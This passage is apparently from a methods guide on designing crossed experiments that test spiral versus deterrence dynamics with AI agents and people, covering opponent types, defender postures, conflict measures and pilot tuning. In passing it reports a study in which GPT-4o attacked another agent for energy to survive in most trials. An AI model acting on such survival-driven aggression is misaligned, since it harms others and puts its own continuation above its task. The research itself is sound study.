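| Secure expansionist | In at least 80% of runs | At most 10 points |
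| Insecure expansionist | In at least 80% of runs | At least 40 points |

The players in the 2013 experiment would have met the 40-point mark, since their rate rose from about 4% to almost 50%. Those in the 2017 experiment would have missed it even if none of them had pressed without a threat. Because observed rates also vary by chance, the experimenter would have to see an opponent take the prize no more than four times in 100 runs to be 95% confident that its true rate is below 10%.

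An opponent that leaves the prize alone and ignores the threat is neither greedy nor afraid. It looks peaceful, so it is easy to mistake for a good security-seeker, but it will probably hold back under both postures, and the test would then miss any spiral.

When an opponent fails, the experimenter should rebuild it and run both probes again. Conflict rates from the main test should play no part in deciding which opponents count as which type. If the experimenter drops every "security-seeker" that did not fight the firm defender, the remaining ones will show a spiral by construction. (Working out the type of an unknown opponent from its behaviour is a different and harder task.)

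### Types set by payoff and types set by instruction

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the payments in the table can serve directly as rewards. The experimenter should switch learning off during the probes, since they could otherwise teach the agent to value unguarded prizes.

An experimenter can give a language-model agent its type either by describing the payoffs and leaving the model to act on them, or by telling the model what kind of character it is playing.

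The description of the payoffs can be just a ranking of outcomes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a repeated game in which each side could attack or do nothing. Every agent was told that its best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing and its second best was peace, so all of them had the hostile player's preferences. Conflict broke out in 65% of the basic games, nearly always in the first period. Some agents justified an attack as a precaution, but without security-seekers for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the conflict came from fear and how much from greed. Swapping the top two outcomes for half of the agents would have added security-seekers. A ranking still cannot separate a secure expansionist from an insecure one, because that depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the others.

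A model may not act on the payoffs it is given. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied all the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by a constant. This should not affect a rational player, but the models' cooperation changed.

The result in this 2026 paper suggests rerunning both probes with every payoff multiplied by ten, which is an easy way to check whether the opponent still passes.

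A persona (a short description of a role's motives) can also outweigh the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave four small open models the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen in an environmental policy game. They varied whether the models received personas and whether they saw the full payoff table. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution and inaction. Models with personas almost never settled on that outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas and with the payoffs in view, two Qwen models reached it in 65% and 90% of runs, while the Llama and Mistral models never did. Across seven wordings of the persona, the models also reached more than two different outcomes per scenario on average. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over, but an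 experimenter using any model should check whether the persona and the payoff table favour different actions.

Small wording changes can matter more than opponent type. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, two agents were running out of energy and could attack each other for it.

In that 2025 experiment, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the standard prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The prompts in a crossed test should therefore be identical for all types except for the lines that set the type. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 attacked under neither prompt, and a model that will not attack even to survive may be unable to play a security-seeker.

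An instruction should state what the opponent values and leave its behaviour open. An agent that attacks after reading "you are aggressive" is only following the instruction. A better instruction would be that extra bays are worth nothing to the agent, but losing its own would halt its fleet. Instructions can also set values by degree. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential* (2026) gave models a score for how much weight a person puts on other people's welfare, and their play came closer to that of human players. Such a score could help set greed, but it does not measure fear, so the threat probe would still be needed.

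The safest approach is to make the instruction and the payoffs agree, then run the probes with each alone to learn which one the model is following. These probes don't establish whether the model will keep following them through a long game.

Both probes are also worth repeating after the main test. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models players whose preferences can change through contact with the other side. If an opponent enters the main test as a security-seeker but starts taking unguarded prizes after many games against a firm defender, the defender's posture has changed the opponent's type, and the opponent's later conflicts no longer belong in the security-seeking cell.

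## Setting the defender's posture

Once the opponents have passed their probes, the experimenter must choose the defender's posture. The firm posture should be one that a believer in deterrence would recommend against an expansionist and that a believer in the spiral model would expect to frighten a security-seeker. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can say that the experimenter tested a caricature of firmness.

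### Why firmness has to be conditional

A threat gives an opponent a reason to hold back only if holding back avoids the punishment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that deterrence therefore needs both a credible threat to punish defiance and a credible assurance not to punish compliance. A Belfer Center newsletter illustrates this with the strategist Thomas Schelling's example that "Stop or I'll shoot" implies the speaker will not shoot someone who stops.

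In the earlier model, the expected penalty rC counts only against attacking. Without the assurance, the defender may be just as likely to penalize an opponent that holds back. rC then counts against both choices and cancels out, leaving an incentive to attack of G + qL. With q at 0.5, this is 3 + 1 = 4 for the secure expansionist, whose incentive against a conditionally firm defender is −0.8. For the security-seeker it is −1 + 5 = 4.

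If the firm posture were unconditional hostility, both types of opponent would attack, and the experimenter would conclude that firmness never deters. Spirals would also look too easy to produce, because a security-seeker that fights a defender already harming it is only defending itself.

The assurance inside a threat also differs from conciliation. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes general reassurance, which makes each side look less threatening to the other, from "coercive assurance", in which the threat is real but carrying it out depends on what the target does. A conciliatory defender offers general reassurance, while a firm one offers only the coercive kind.

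*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more credible and severe also make the assurance harder to believe. In the model's terms, raising r tends to raise q. Conditional firmness can therefore still frighten a security-seeker, so the experimenter should keep this tradeoff in the design.

### People with different motives and a programmed partner

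Psychologists have been crossing people's motives with a partner's strategy since the 1970s, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players think their partner is another person, but it is a program that always cooperates, always defects, or plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move.

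The researchers first sort the players by how they like to divide points with a stranger. *Prosocials* want a high total, split equally, *individualists* want as much as possible for themselves, and *competitors* want to finish ahead of the other person. Prosocials are the closest to security-seekers, because they would rather share than exploit. The other two groups have reasons to exploit a partner.

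Kuhlman and Marshello published the classic experiment of this kind in 1975. According to Van den Bergh, Dewitte and De Cremer (2005), in *Are Prosocials Unique in Their Egalitarianism?*, individualists exploited the partner that always cooperated but cooperated with tit-for-tat, while competitors defected against both. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so a player cannot exploit it for long, and individualists earn more by cooperating. Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, add that prosocials cooperated with both of these partners but stopped cooperating with the partner that always defected. Individualists did not cooperate with that partner either, and competitors did not cooperate with any of the partners.

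Whether these results show the spiral pattern or the deterrence pattern depends on which partner counts as firm. If it is tit-for-tat, the individualists show the deterrence pattern, since they exploited the conciliatory partner and held back against the firm one. But the prosocials held back against both, so there is no spiral. If the firm partner is the one that always defects, the prosocials show the spiral pattern, but the individualists defected against both partners, so there is no deterrence. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and never defects first, so a prosocial has no reason to fear it. An individualist, meanwhile, gains nothing by holding back against a partner that always defects. A fair test should use a firm posture that is as conditional as tit-for-tat but doesn't open with a move that shows it to be harmless.

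Van Lange and Visser ran a similar experiment and analysed 135 people: 65 prosocials, 39 individualists and 31 competitors. Each person met all three partners, and the researchers used all six possible orders. The table gives the average number of cooperative choices out of four.

| Player's motive | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
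| Prosocial | 2.80 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| Individualist | 2.86 | 2.54 | 1.03 |
| Competitor | 2.30 | 1.68 | 0.64 |

Every group cooperated least with the partner that always defected, so the interaction between motive and partner was statistically significant (F(4,258) = 3.95, p < 0.005) but not a reversal. Compared with the partner that always cooperated, constant defection reduced cooperation by 1.93 choices among prosocials, 1.83 among individualists and 1.66 among competitors. Cooperation also fell in every group if tit-for-tat is treated as the firm partner, by 0.02, 0.32 and 0.62 choices respectively. Competitors had the strongest wish to beat their partner, yet they cooperated less with the partner that punished defection than with the one that never did.

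### Why the two experiments disagree about individualists

Kuhlman and Marshello's individualists exploited the partner that always cooperated, but individualists in Van Lange and Visser's later experiment cooperated with it slightly more than with tit-for-tat. Van Lange and Visser had expected this because they had changed the game so that the player and the partner took turns choosing which of five payoff tables would apply to the next two rounds. The tables differed in how much each side's choices affected the other, so the partner had some power over what the player could earn. Van Lange and Visser suggest that this power encouraged individualists to cooperate.

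The payoff tables suggest a simpler explanation. Against a cooperative partner, a player who cooperated instead of defecting gave up 48 points in the first table but only 16 in the fifth. Individualists facing the cooperative partner chose tables averaging 4.31 on the scale from one to five, so they gave up few points by cooperating. Van Lange and Visser had no comparison group without a choice of tables, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

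A later experiment suggests that the choice of tables may not be the full explanation. In 2009, Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, had 204 people deliver parcels for a programmed partner, with faster delivery counting as more cooperative. The task had no tables to choose from, but people still cooperated about as much with a consistently cooperative partner as with tit-for-tat. The researchers did not sort players by motive, however, so individualists may have behaved differently from the rest.

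Older results are closer to Kuhlman and Marshello's. In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967), Keiffer and Deutsch told all their players to make as much money as they could, which in effect asked everyone to be an individualist. In the basic two-player game, people averaged 17.2 cooperative choices in 30 rounds with a partner that always cooperated, 21.7 with one that played tit-for-tat and 8.0 with one that always defected. Only six people faced each partner, and the number of times each person cooperated with tit-for-tat ranged from 1 to 30.

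The order changed when Keiffer and Deutsch presented the same payoffs differently. In one version, the instructions split each payoff into what a choice gave the player and what it gave the other person, so players could see that defecting gained them 20 cents and cost the other person 30. With these instructions, people cooperated in 26.2 rounds with the constant cooperator and 13.5 with tit-for-tat. The payoffs, their presentation and any power to change them should therefore be the same under every posture.

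Phelps and Russell (2023) ran a similar test on a language model in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*. They gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish roles and paired it with four scripted partners, including two versions of tit-for-tat that differed only in their opening move. In one version of the model, a cooperative opening raised the odds of cooperation in every role, multiplying them by about 2.2 for competitive roles and up to 6.8 for cooperative ones. Again, the role changed the size of the effect but not its direction. GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the study's design is now more useful than its numbers.

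### Firmness that only defends and firmness that also threatens

Keiffer and Deutsch mention another 1967 experiment, by Deutsch and colleagues, in which a "non-punitive" partner drew more cooperation than either a punitive or an altruistic one. That partner did not return hostility but kept the other player from gaining by it. In the robot depot, the equivalent would be a defender that refuses to give up bays and protects them with guards that cannot leave their posts.

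In the earlier model, a defender like this holds back both types because r rises and q does not. An experimenter who used only this kind of firmness might therefore conclude that spirals do not happen.

The main firm posture should instead include guards that could also seize bays but never do so to an opponent that holds back. A defensive version, whose guards cannot seize bays, is worth adding as a separate posture with the same chance of resistance and the same penalty. If security-seekers attack the threatening defender and leave the defensive one alone, they are reacting to the guards' ability to seize bays. If they attack both, the cause may be the refusal to make concessions or the penalty.

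### Writing the postures down

The experimenter should write each posture as a set of rules before the test begins. Here is one possible set for the robot depot.

| Posture | Before the opponent's first move | If the opponent asks for a bay | If the opponent seizes a bay | If the opponent holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | Posts no guards and says it wants no dispute | Gives one | Resists 20% of the time | Leaves it alone |
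| Neutral | Posts one guard and says nothing | Gives one half the time | Resists 50% of the time | Leaves it alone |
| Firm | Posts two guards, warns that it will punish any seizure and promises not to attack otherwise | Refuses | Resists 80% of the time | Leaves it alone |
| Reciprocating | Posts one guard and says it will answer in kind | Gives one if the opponent's last move was peaceful | Seizes one back | Leaves it alone |

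The conciliatory and firm postures are enough to test for a reversal, and the neutral posture helps explain any difference between them. In the invented rates used earlier, security-seekers fight 20% of conciliatory defenders and 50% of firm ones. If they also fight 20% of neutral defenders, firmness provoked the extra conflicts. If they fight 50% of neutral defenders, firmness provoked no extra conflicts, and conciliation reduced conflict by reassuring the security-seekers.

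The reciprocating posture is a useful addition because many people would recommend it, but it cannot replace the firm one. Its behaviour depends on the opponent's, so different types of opponent face different behaviour. In Van Lange and Visser's experiment, prosocials defected against tit-for-tat about 30% of the time and competitors about 58%. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent, so competitors met a much harsher partner even though the program was the same.

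Conciliation and firmness need to be comparably strong because a weak version of either may fail for reasons that neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model addresses. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, varied both the strength of punishment and whether the punisher publicly committed to it beforehand. Punishment sometimes reduced cooperation, as it had in earlier experiments, but not when the punishment was stronger. A security-seeker's attack on a weakly firm defender might therefore be poor evidence of how it would respond to a strongly firm one. In the table, conciliation and firmness are equally far from neutral in both concessions and resistance.

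Postures can also be too similar. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested older language models against partners that cooperated at random with different probabilities. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a sharp change in the behavior of two of those models when the partner defected in about 30% of rounds. If both postures fell on the same side of such a threshold, changing the posture would seem to have no effect, so a short pilot with several posture strengths is worthwhile.

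A conditional defender must also respond reliably enough that its opponent earns more from restraint than from exploitation. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* calculates the required reliability when a partner copies the player's last move only some of the time. With Keiffer and Deutsch's payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 10 cents, mutual defection costs each 10, and exploiting the other gains 20 while the victim loses 20. If the partner copies with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, constant cooperation earns 10p − 20(1 − p) per round and constant defection earns −10p + 20(1 − p). Cooperation is better only if p is above two-thirds. If the partner copies 80% of the time, cooperation earns 4 cents a round. At 60%, cooperation loses 2 cents and defection gains 2, so an opponent would earn more by exploiting a defender with that response rate, even though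 the defender may look firm.

The opponent should see the posture before its first move, because an attack made before then cannot be a response to it. In most experiments with people, players could learn their partner's strategy only from the partner's moves. Van Lange and Visser dealt with this by leaving the first two choices out of their analysis. An opening statement and visible guards avoid the problem, and the opponent's instructions can explain what the guards can do.

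A script is the safest way to produce these postures because it follows the same rules in every run and cannot adjust to the opponent's type. A language model instructed to be firm can answer unexpected messages and is more like a defender that someone might deploy, but it may soften under pressure. It makes sense to use the script for the main test and then repeat the test with the instructed model.

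### Checking that the opponent noticed

An opponent that behaves the same way under both postures may not have noticed the difference. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and extortionate scripts. The two models without extended reasoning cooperated an average of 3 percentage points less with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones. The three reasoning models cooperated an average of 29 points more with the generous scripts, with gaps ranging from 2 points for Olmo to 53 for Qwen. After a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's gap rose to 80 points. Qwen could evidently tell the scripts apart better than its first results suggested, so behaviour alone is a poor check of whether an opponent has noticed the defender's posture.

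It is better to ask the opponent how likely the defender is to attack if the opponent holds back, and how likely the defender is to resist if the opponent attacks. The answers estimate q and r respectively, the two quantities posture is supposed to change, and both should be clearly higher under firmness. The test has little chance of finding a spiral if q does not rise, or of finding deterrence if r does not.

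Keiffer and Deutsch asked people in every round what they expected the other player to do. They called defection exploitation if the person expected cooperation, and defence if the person expected defection. In five of their six games, exploitation was most common against the partner that always cooperated. Defensive defection was most common against the partner that always defected. The same distinction would help show whether an opponent attacked a firm defender out of fear.

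Asking a model about an attack may lead it to consider one. Because the agents are software, the experimenter can avoid this by copying the run just after the opponent sees the posture, questioning the copy, and letting the original continue undisturbed.

If the answers show that most opponents missed the posture, the experimenter should rewrite it and start again. Dropping only the runs where the opponent answered wrongly is risky, because opponents that overlook a threat may differ from those that overlook a concession. Van Lange and Visser excluded eight people who failed a quiz on the rules, but the quiz came before anyone met a partner, so the partner's strategy could not have affected who failed.

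### When the defender departs from its posture

Accidental departures from a posture can change how it looks to the other player. In some of Klapwijk and Van Lange's conditions, roadblocks that the player did not know about delayed the partner's deliveries. When this happened in half the rounds, trust in the tit-for-tat partner fell from 3.98 to 2.63 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 2.64 for an openly uncooperative partner without roadblocks. Players also became much more likely to think that the tit-for-tat partner wanted to earn more than they did. A firm defender that sometimes mistakes restraint for an attack may similarly seem unconditionally hostile.

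In a 2002 experiment, *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that a little generosity solved this problem. When errors were present, a partner that gave back one more coin than it had received drew more cooperation than one that played strict tit-for-tat. If errors are unavoidable in the game, this generous rule is better for the reciprocating posture. Generosity would make the firm posture less firm, so for that posture it is better to remove the errors.

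An instructed defender can also depart from its posture because of what the opponent does. Suppose that expansionists fight 40 of 100 firm defenders and 70 of 100 conciliatory ones. Suppose also that in 20 of the firm runs the defender gives in to an aggressive demand, and that 16 of those runs end in conflict. Discarding the 20 runs leaves 24 conflicts in 80, which lowers the firm cell's conflict rate from 40% to 30%. Moving them to the conciliatory cell is worse because it also raises that cell's rate to 72%, so the apparent effect of firmness grows from −30 points to −42. Both corrections remove the most aggressive opponents from the firm cell and wrongly attribute the resulting drop in conflict to firmness.

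The experimenter should therefore analyse every run under the posture originally assigned to it, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. This measures the effect of telling a defender to be firm, including any runs in which it lapses. The experimenter should also report how often the defender departed from each posture with each type of opponent, and use a stricter script if departures are common.

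The same rule applies to runs that produce no usable answer. Phelps and Russell left out games in which GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid choice. This removed about 4% of the planned prisoner's dilemma games for cooperative roles and 14% for competitive ones. If a model refuses more often when the defender threatens it, leaving out the refusals will distort the measured effect of firmness. The experimenter can count the refusals in each cell and calculate the conflict rate twice, first treating them all as peaceful and then treating them all as conflicts. With 40 conflicts and 10 refusals in 100 runs, the rate lies between 40% and 50%.

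## Choosing the game, the measure of conflict and the baseline

Well-built opponents and clear postures are of no use if the game leaves the opponent no room to change its behaviour, or if the measure of conflict counts the wrong acts. Both faults are easy to miss because the experiment still produces clean-looking conflict rates.

### A game that would spoil the test

An experimenter might reasonably borrow the security-dilemma game that Chupilkin published in May 2026, because it is simple and well documented. In each period, the agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after the first period in which anyone attacks. In the baseline version, two agents play without knowing how many periods there will be. The other three versions each change one thing, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there are exactly ten periods, or letting them send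 public messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
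| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Chupilkin tested whether language models reproduce the familiar predictions that extra rivals and a known end make war more likely and that communication makes it less likely. They did, and no model moved in the wrong direction. The study did not aim to compare postures or opponent types. Every agent chose freely and had the same expansionist ranking of outcomes. The problems below arise only when the game is used for the crossed test.

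### No room to move

Sonnet never attacked in the baseline game, so a conciliatory defender could not have lowered its conflict rate there (a *floor effect*). The version with a known last period has the opposite problem, a *ceiling effect*, because all 80 of its games ended in war and no posture could have raised the rate. The pooled baseline of 65% can hide such limits because it is far from both 0% and 100%, but it isn't representative of any of the four models.

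Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons between opponents. Adding a third agent raised the war rate by 30 points for Sonnet and by only 5 for GPT-5, which might suggest that GPT-5 hardly minds a second rival. But GPT-5 started at 95% and could not have risen by more than 5. If these two models were the two opponent types, an experimenter would report an interaction of 25 points that might come entirely from where each one started. (Each rate also rests on only 20 games, too few to reveal any but very large effects.)

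The logistic version of the earlier model shows how much a poorly chosen game can hide. The first row below repeats that model's attack rates. The other rows add 3 to, or subtract 3 from, every opponent's incentive to attack, as a change in the effort of attacking would.

| Game | Security-seeker, conciliation → firmness | Secure expansionist, conciliation → firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% → 69% | 87% → 31% |
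| Attacking is more attractive | 85% → 98% | 99% → 90% |
| Attacking is less attractive | 1% → 10% | 25% → 2% |

Firmness changes the incentives by the same amount in all three games, but the interaction in the second and third is less than a third of its size in the first, although the effects keep their signs. A floor or ceiling shrinks differences without turning a rise into a fall, so it cannot create a reversal, though it can hide one or create a false interaction in which both effects have the same sign.

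Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated experiments with two crossed factors and found that floors and ceilings made standard tests miss both main effects and interactions. Transforming the data helped only when the transformation suited the kind of floor or ceiling, and no transformation can help if every run ends the same way.

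Šimkovic and Träuble also describe a dispute that shows why it is better to deal with the problem beforehand. In 2008, Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no such difference, and Schnall blamed a ceiling effect, because many people in the replication had given the harshest possible rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways, mostly to show that a ceiling could not explain the failure, but disagreed on how to measure its impact. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend studying how a measure behaves before relying on it, which for the crossed test means running a pilot.

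The ceiling in Chupilkin's game arises because the agents know when the game ends. With these payoffs, an agent does better to attack in the tenth period whatever the other does, because there is no future peace to protect. Both agents can foresee this, so they also gain nothing from restraint in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Gemini and GPT-5 spelled out this argument in their private notes. But the argument only holds for agents that prefer exploitation to peace. A security-seeker that trusts its partner has no reason to attack in the last period, so announcing the end would tend to push only the expansionists to the ceiling. The crossed test should therefore not tell the agents how many rounds there will be.

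### Attacks that come before the posture

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in period 1, before either agent had seen the other act. An experimenter who relied on a defender's moves to show whether it was firm or conciliatory would therefore learn almost nothing from this game about how opponents respond to either posture.

War broke out in 34 games in the version with messages, compared with 52 in the version without. The whole decline was in wars that began in period 1, which fell from 51 to 33. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so nothing they read in the messages can explain the decline. Perhaps just knowing that they would be able to talk made them more patient.

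Dropping the first-period wars and studying the rest would not help. Only 29 of the 80 baseline games reached period 2, and 20 of those were Sonnet's, so most of the remaining games would come from the one model that never attacked.

The opening statement and visible guards described earlier show the opponent the defender's posture before its first choice. If the defender's conduct must also show that posture, the experimenter can script the early rounds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does this to study how the language of a prompt affects a model's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It scripts nine rounds of escalating history and lets the model choose only in the tenth, so that the model's earlier choices cannot explain any difference. In a crossed test, the opponent's scripted moves should be peaceful and identical in every cell. Otherwise, a later attack might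 only continue a conflict that the experimenter started.

### Moves that let each failure happen

A game also needs moves that allow both fear and punishment. Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, so a defender can never respond to one. It can resist only by attacking in the same period, before it knows what the opponent has chosen. In the earlier model, q was the chance that the defender strikes first and r the chance that it resists. In Chupilkin's game, q and r are equal, so a defender that is more likely to resist is also more likely to attack a peaceful opponent. A defender can be conditionally firm, resisting attacks without striking first, only if the game continues after an attack.

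The contest in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* has the opposite flaw. An attacker and a defender receive 10 units each and decide how many to spend. Each side keeps what it does not spend, but if the attacker spends more than the defender, it also takes whatever the defender kept. An attacker that spends 6 against a defender that spends 4 ends with 10 units and the defender with none. If the defender also spends 6, both end with 4. Since only one side can attack, nobody will mistake defence for aggression, so the contest is well suited to studying deterrence. But the attacker has nothing to fear, so q is zero and a spiral cannot occur.

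How frightened players behave also depends on whether they can protect themselves without hurting anyone. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) used a version of the preemptive strike game in which pressing a red button cost a player 10 coins and the other player 100. When both players had a button, 57% pressed it. The researchers then added a blue button, which cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. With both buttons available, 13% pressed red and 46% pressed blue. *War or Peace?* gave American, Chinese and Japanese players the same two buttons, and most of those who had pressed red switched to blue.

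A protective move that sacrifices little payoff could therefore keep conflict among security-seekers so close to its minimum that the experimenter would see no spirals. Leaving the move out makes spirals easier to produce, but the result then applies only to situations where attacking is the best available protection. Neither version is neutral. The main test can leave the protective move out, and a second version can include it to show how far the result depends on its absence.

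Liu and colleagues also found that 32% of players pressed the red button when the other player had none and posed no threat. In the original version of the game, only about 4% did. Some of these attacks may reflect confusion or a wish to try the button, so the game's instructions need testing with a harmless defender before anyone interprets attacks as evidence of fear.

### What to count as conflict

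HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report on how analysts assess deterrence, says their common errors include failing to define the behaviour to be deterred, using indicators that do not measure it, and confusing the defender with the challenger. All three errors can enter the crossed test through its definition of conflict.

The table uses the invented rates from earlier to show how the definition of conflict affects the totals per 100 runs. It compares three definitions and assumes that the opponent attacks at most once per run, that the conciliatory defender resists 20% of attacks and the firm one 80%, and that the firm defender opens every run with a warning.

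| What the experimenter counts | Security-seeker, conciliation → firmness | Expansionist, conciliation → firmness |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's first attack | 20 → 50 | 70 → 40 |
| Every hostile act by either side | 24 → 190 | 84 → 172 |
| Only attacks that the defender resists | 4 → 40 | 14 → 32 |

The first definition shows the reversal, but under the other two, firmness seems to provoke both types. One of these counts every hostile act, including the firm defender's own warnings and punishments. Against expansionists, the firm defender's total of 172 consists of 40 attacks, 32 acts of resistance and 100 warnings. Even without the warnings, the fall in conflict would be 12 rather than 30. The other counts only resisted attacks, which is roughly what people mean by war. Expansionists attack the conciliatory defender 70 times, but 56 of those attacks are not counted because it does not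 fight back.

Political scientists have dealt with the second problem by separating the attack from the response. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) distinguishes three outcomes: the attacker leaves things as they are, it attacks and the defender gives in, or it attacks and the defender fights. Deterrence has failed in the last two. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds, 2003) similarly focuses on a potential challenger's decision whether to start a dispute.

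Psychologists have more experience with the problem of provocation. In a common laboratory test of aggression, two people compete to press a button faster, and the winner blasts the loser with noise. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 published ways of turning the noise settings into a score. In data from three experiments, different methods gave contradictory results on the same data. One earlier team had used only the first of 25 rounds because it was the only unprovoked one. In later rounds, people's settings converged with their opponent's, so the scores partly measured the opponent's behaviour.

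The best main measure for the crossed test is therefore the opponent's first unprovoked attack, meaning one made before the defender has attacked. The defender's refusals, warnings and guards do not count as attacks, because they are part of the posture under test. A scripted defender never attacks first, so the opponent's first attack on it is always unprovoked. If a language-model defender breaks its instructions and attacks first, the run stays in its cell and counts as having no unprovoked attack.

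When the subjects are people, this measure is unreliable because each person plays only a few unprovoked rounds, as Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021) point out in *Proactive vs. Reactive Aggression Within Two Modified Versions of the Taylor Aggression*. They built a game in which the opponent could not provoke anyone, so all 40 rounds counted, but that design would remove the firm defender's threat. With AI agents, the experimenter can instead start many separate runs, with no memory carried between them, and record the agent's first attack, if any, in each.

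Before seeing the results, the experimenter should choose the measure and decide which runs to count. Research on alliances shows how much the choice of cases can matter. One team of scholars concluded that defensive alliances provoke conflict, and another that they deter it. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* argues that both teams included cases that could not answer the question. Its reanalysis suggests that defensive alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliance, and deter it when they have one.

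### The defender's losses

A conciliatory defender could hand over all six charging bays on request, and the main measure would show no conflict because the opponent never needed to attack. Historians face the same difficulty with Munich in 1938, when Czechoslovakia lost territory without a battle. Fearon notes that Huth and Russett counted large concessions made under threat of force as deterrence failures, but that classical deterrence theory provides no way to determine how large a concession must be to count as one.

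*Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, which covers crises from 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. This choice mattered because compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power. An experimenter does not need to decide how many lost bays count as a midpoint, and can instead report the defender's average losses alongside the attack rate and let readers weigh them.

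Those losses should include damage from fighting as well as lost bays. Suppose an unresisted attack takes three bays and a resisted one takes none. At the rates above, security-seekers seize an average of 0.48 bays per run from a conciliatory defender and 0.3 from a firm one, even though they attack the firm one more than twice as often. Counting only bays would make firmness look better against both types and would leave out the damage from the additional fights.

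### Tuning the baseline with a pilot

As the last step before the main test, the experimenter adjusts the payoffs until each type attacks a neutral defender in roughly 30% to 70% of runs, so that the attack rate has at least 30 points of room to rise or fall. This range is a rule of thumb, and an experimenter who expects larger effects should aim closer to 50%.

The pilot should use only the neutral posture. An experimenter who also tried the firm and conciliatory defenders and adjusted the payoffs until the results looked interesting would be selecting for a reversal. About 100 runs per opponent type are enough to start with, since the observed rate will then usually fall within 10 percentage points of the true rate.

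In the earlier model, the first payoff to adjust is G, the gain from attacking, because it only moves the baseline incentive. Changing L (the loss from being struck first) or C (the cost of meeting resistance) would change the effect that the test is supposed to measure.

Suppose the neutral defender lies halfway between the other two, with q = 0.275 and r = 0.5. The security-seeker, with G = −1, L = 10 and C = 4, has an incentive of −0.25 and attacks in 44% of runs. A secure expansionist with G = 5, L = 2 and C = 6 has an incentive of 2.55 and attacks in 93%, which is too close to the 100% ceiling. Lowering its prize to G = 3 reduces the rate to 63%.

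Adjusting G has limits, because G also defines the types. A security-seeker that almost never attacks cannot be given a reward for taking bays, because it would then stop being a security-seeker. The experimenter can instead make attacking take less effort. If that is not enough, they can raise what the opponent stands to lose and report that this also makes a spiral more likely. The insecure expansionist may not fit the range. With G = 3, L = 10 and C = 4, it attacks the neutral defender in 98% of runs, and only a barely greedy version would attack in fewer than 70%. Its attack rate can stay near the ceiling as long as nobody takes its small response to firmness as evidence that it does not care about posture.

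After each change, the experimenter should repeat the two probes, since a smaller prize may no longer tempt the expansionist. Once both types are in range, the experimenter should fix the payoffs and confirm the rates with a fresh set of neutral runs, in case the earlier result arose by chance. The pilot runs should not enter the main analysis. Each model needs its own pilot, because in Chupilkin's baseline game Sonnet was at the floor and GPT-5 just below the ceiling under the same rules.

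A neutral rate in the middle of the range also lets the experimenter measure the effect of each policy separately. In the model, the secure expansionist attacks 87% of conciliatory defenders, 63% of neutral ones and 31% of firm ones. Of the 56-point difference between conciliation and firmness, 24 points come from conciliation tempting the opponent and 32 from firmness deterring it.

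## Running the test with agents that learn by reinforcement

Once the pilot has fixed the payoffs, the experimenter can train the opponents. A reinforcement-learning opponent gets its type directly from its rewards, but it has never read about threats or wars. The defender's posture can affect it only through what it observes and what has followed similar observations before, so it can't learn that a warning signals retaliation until retaliation has followed one.

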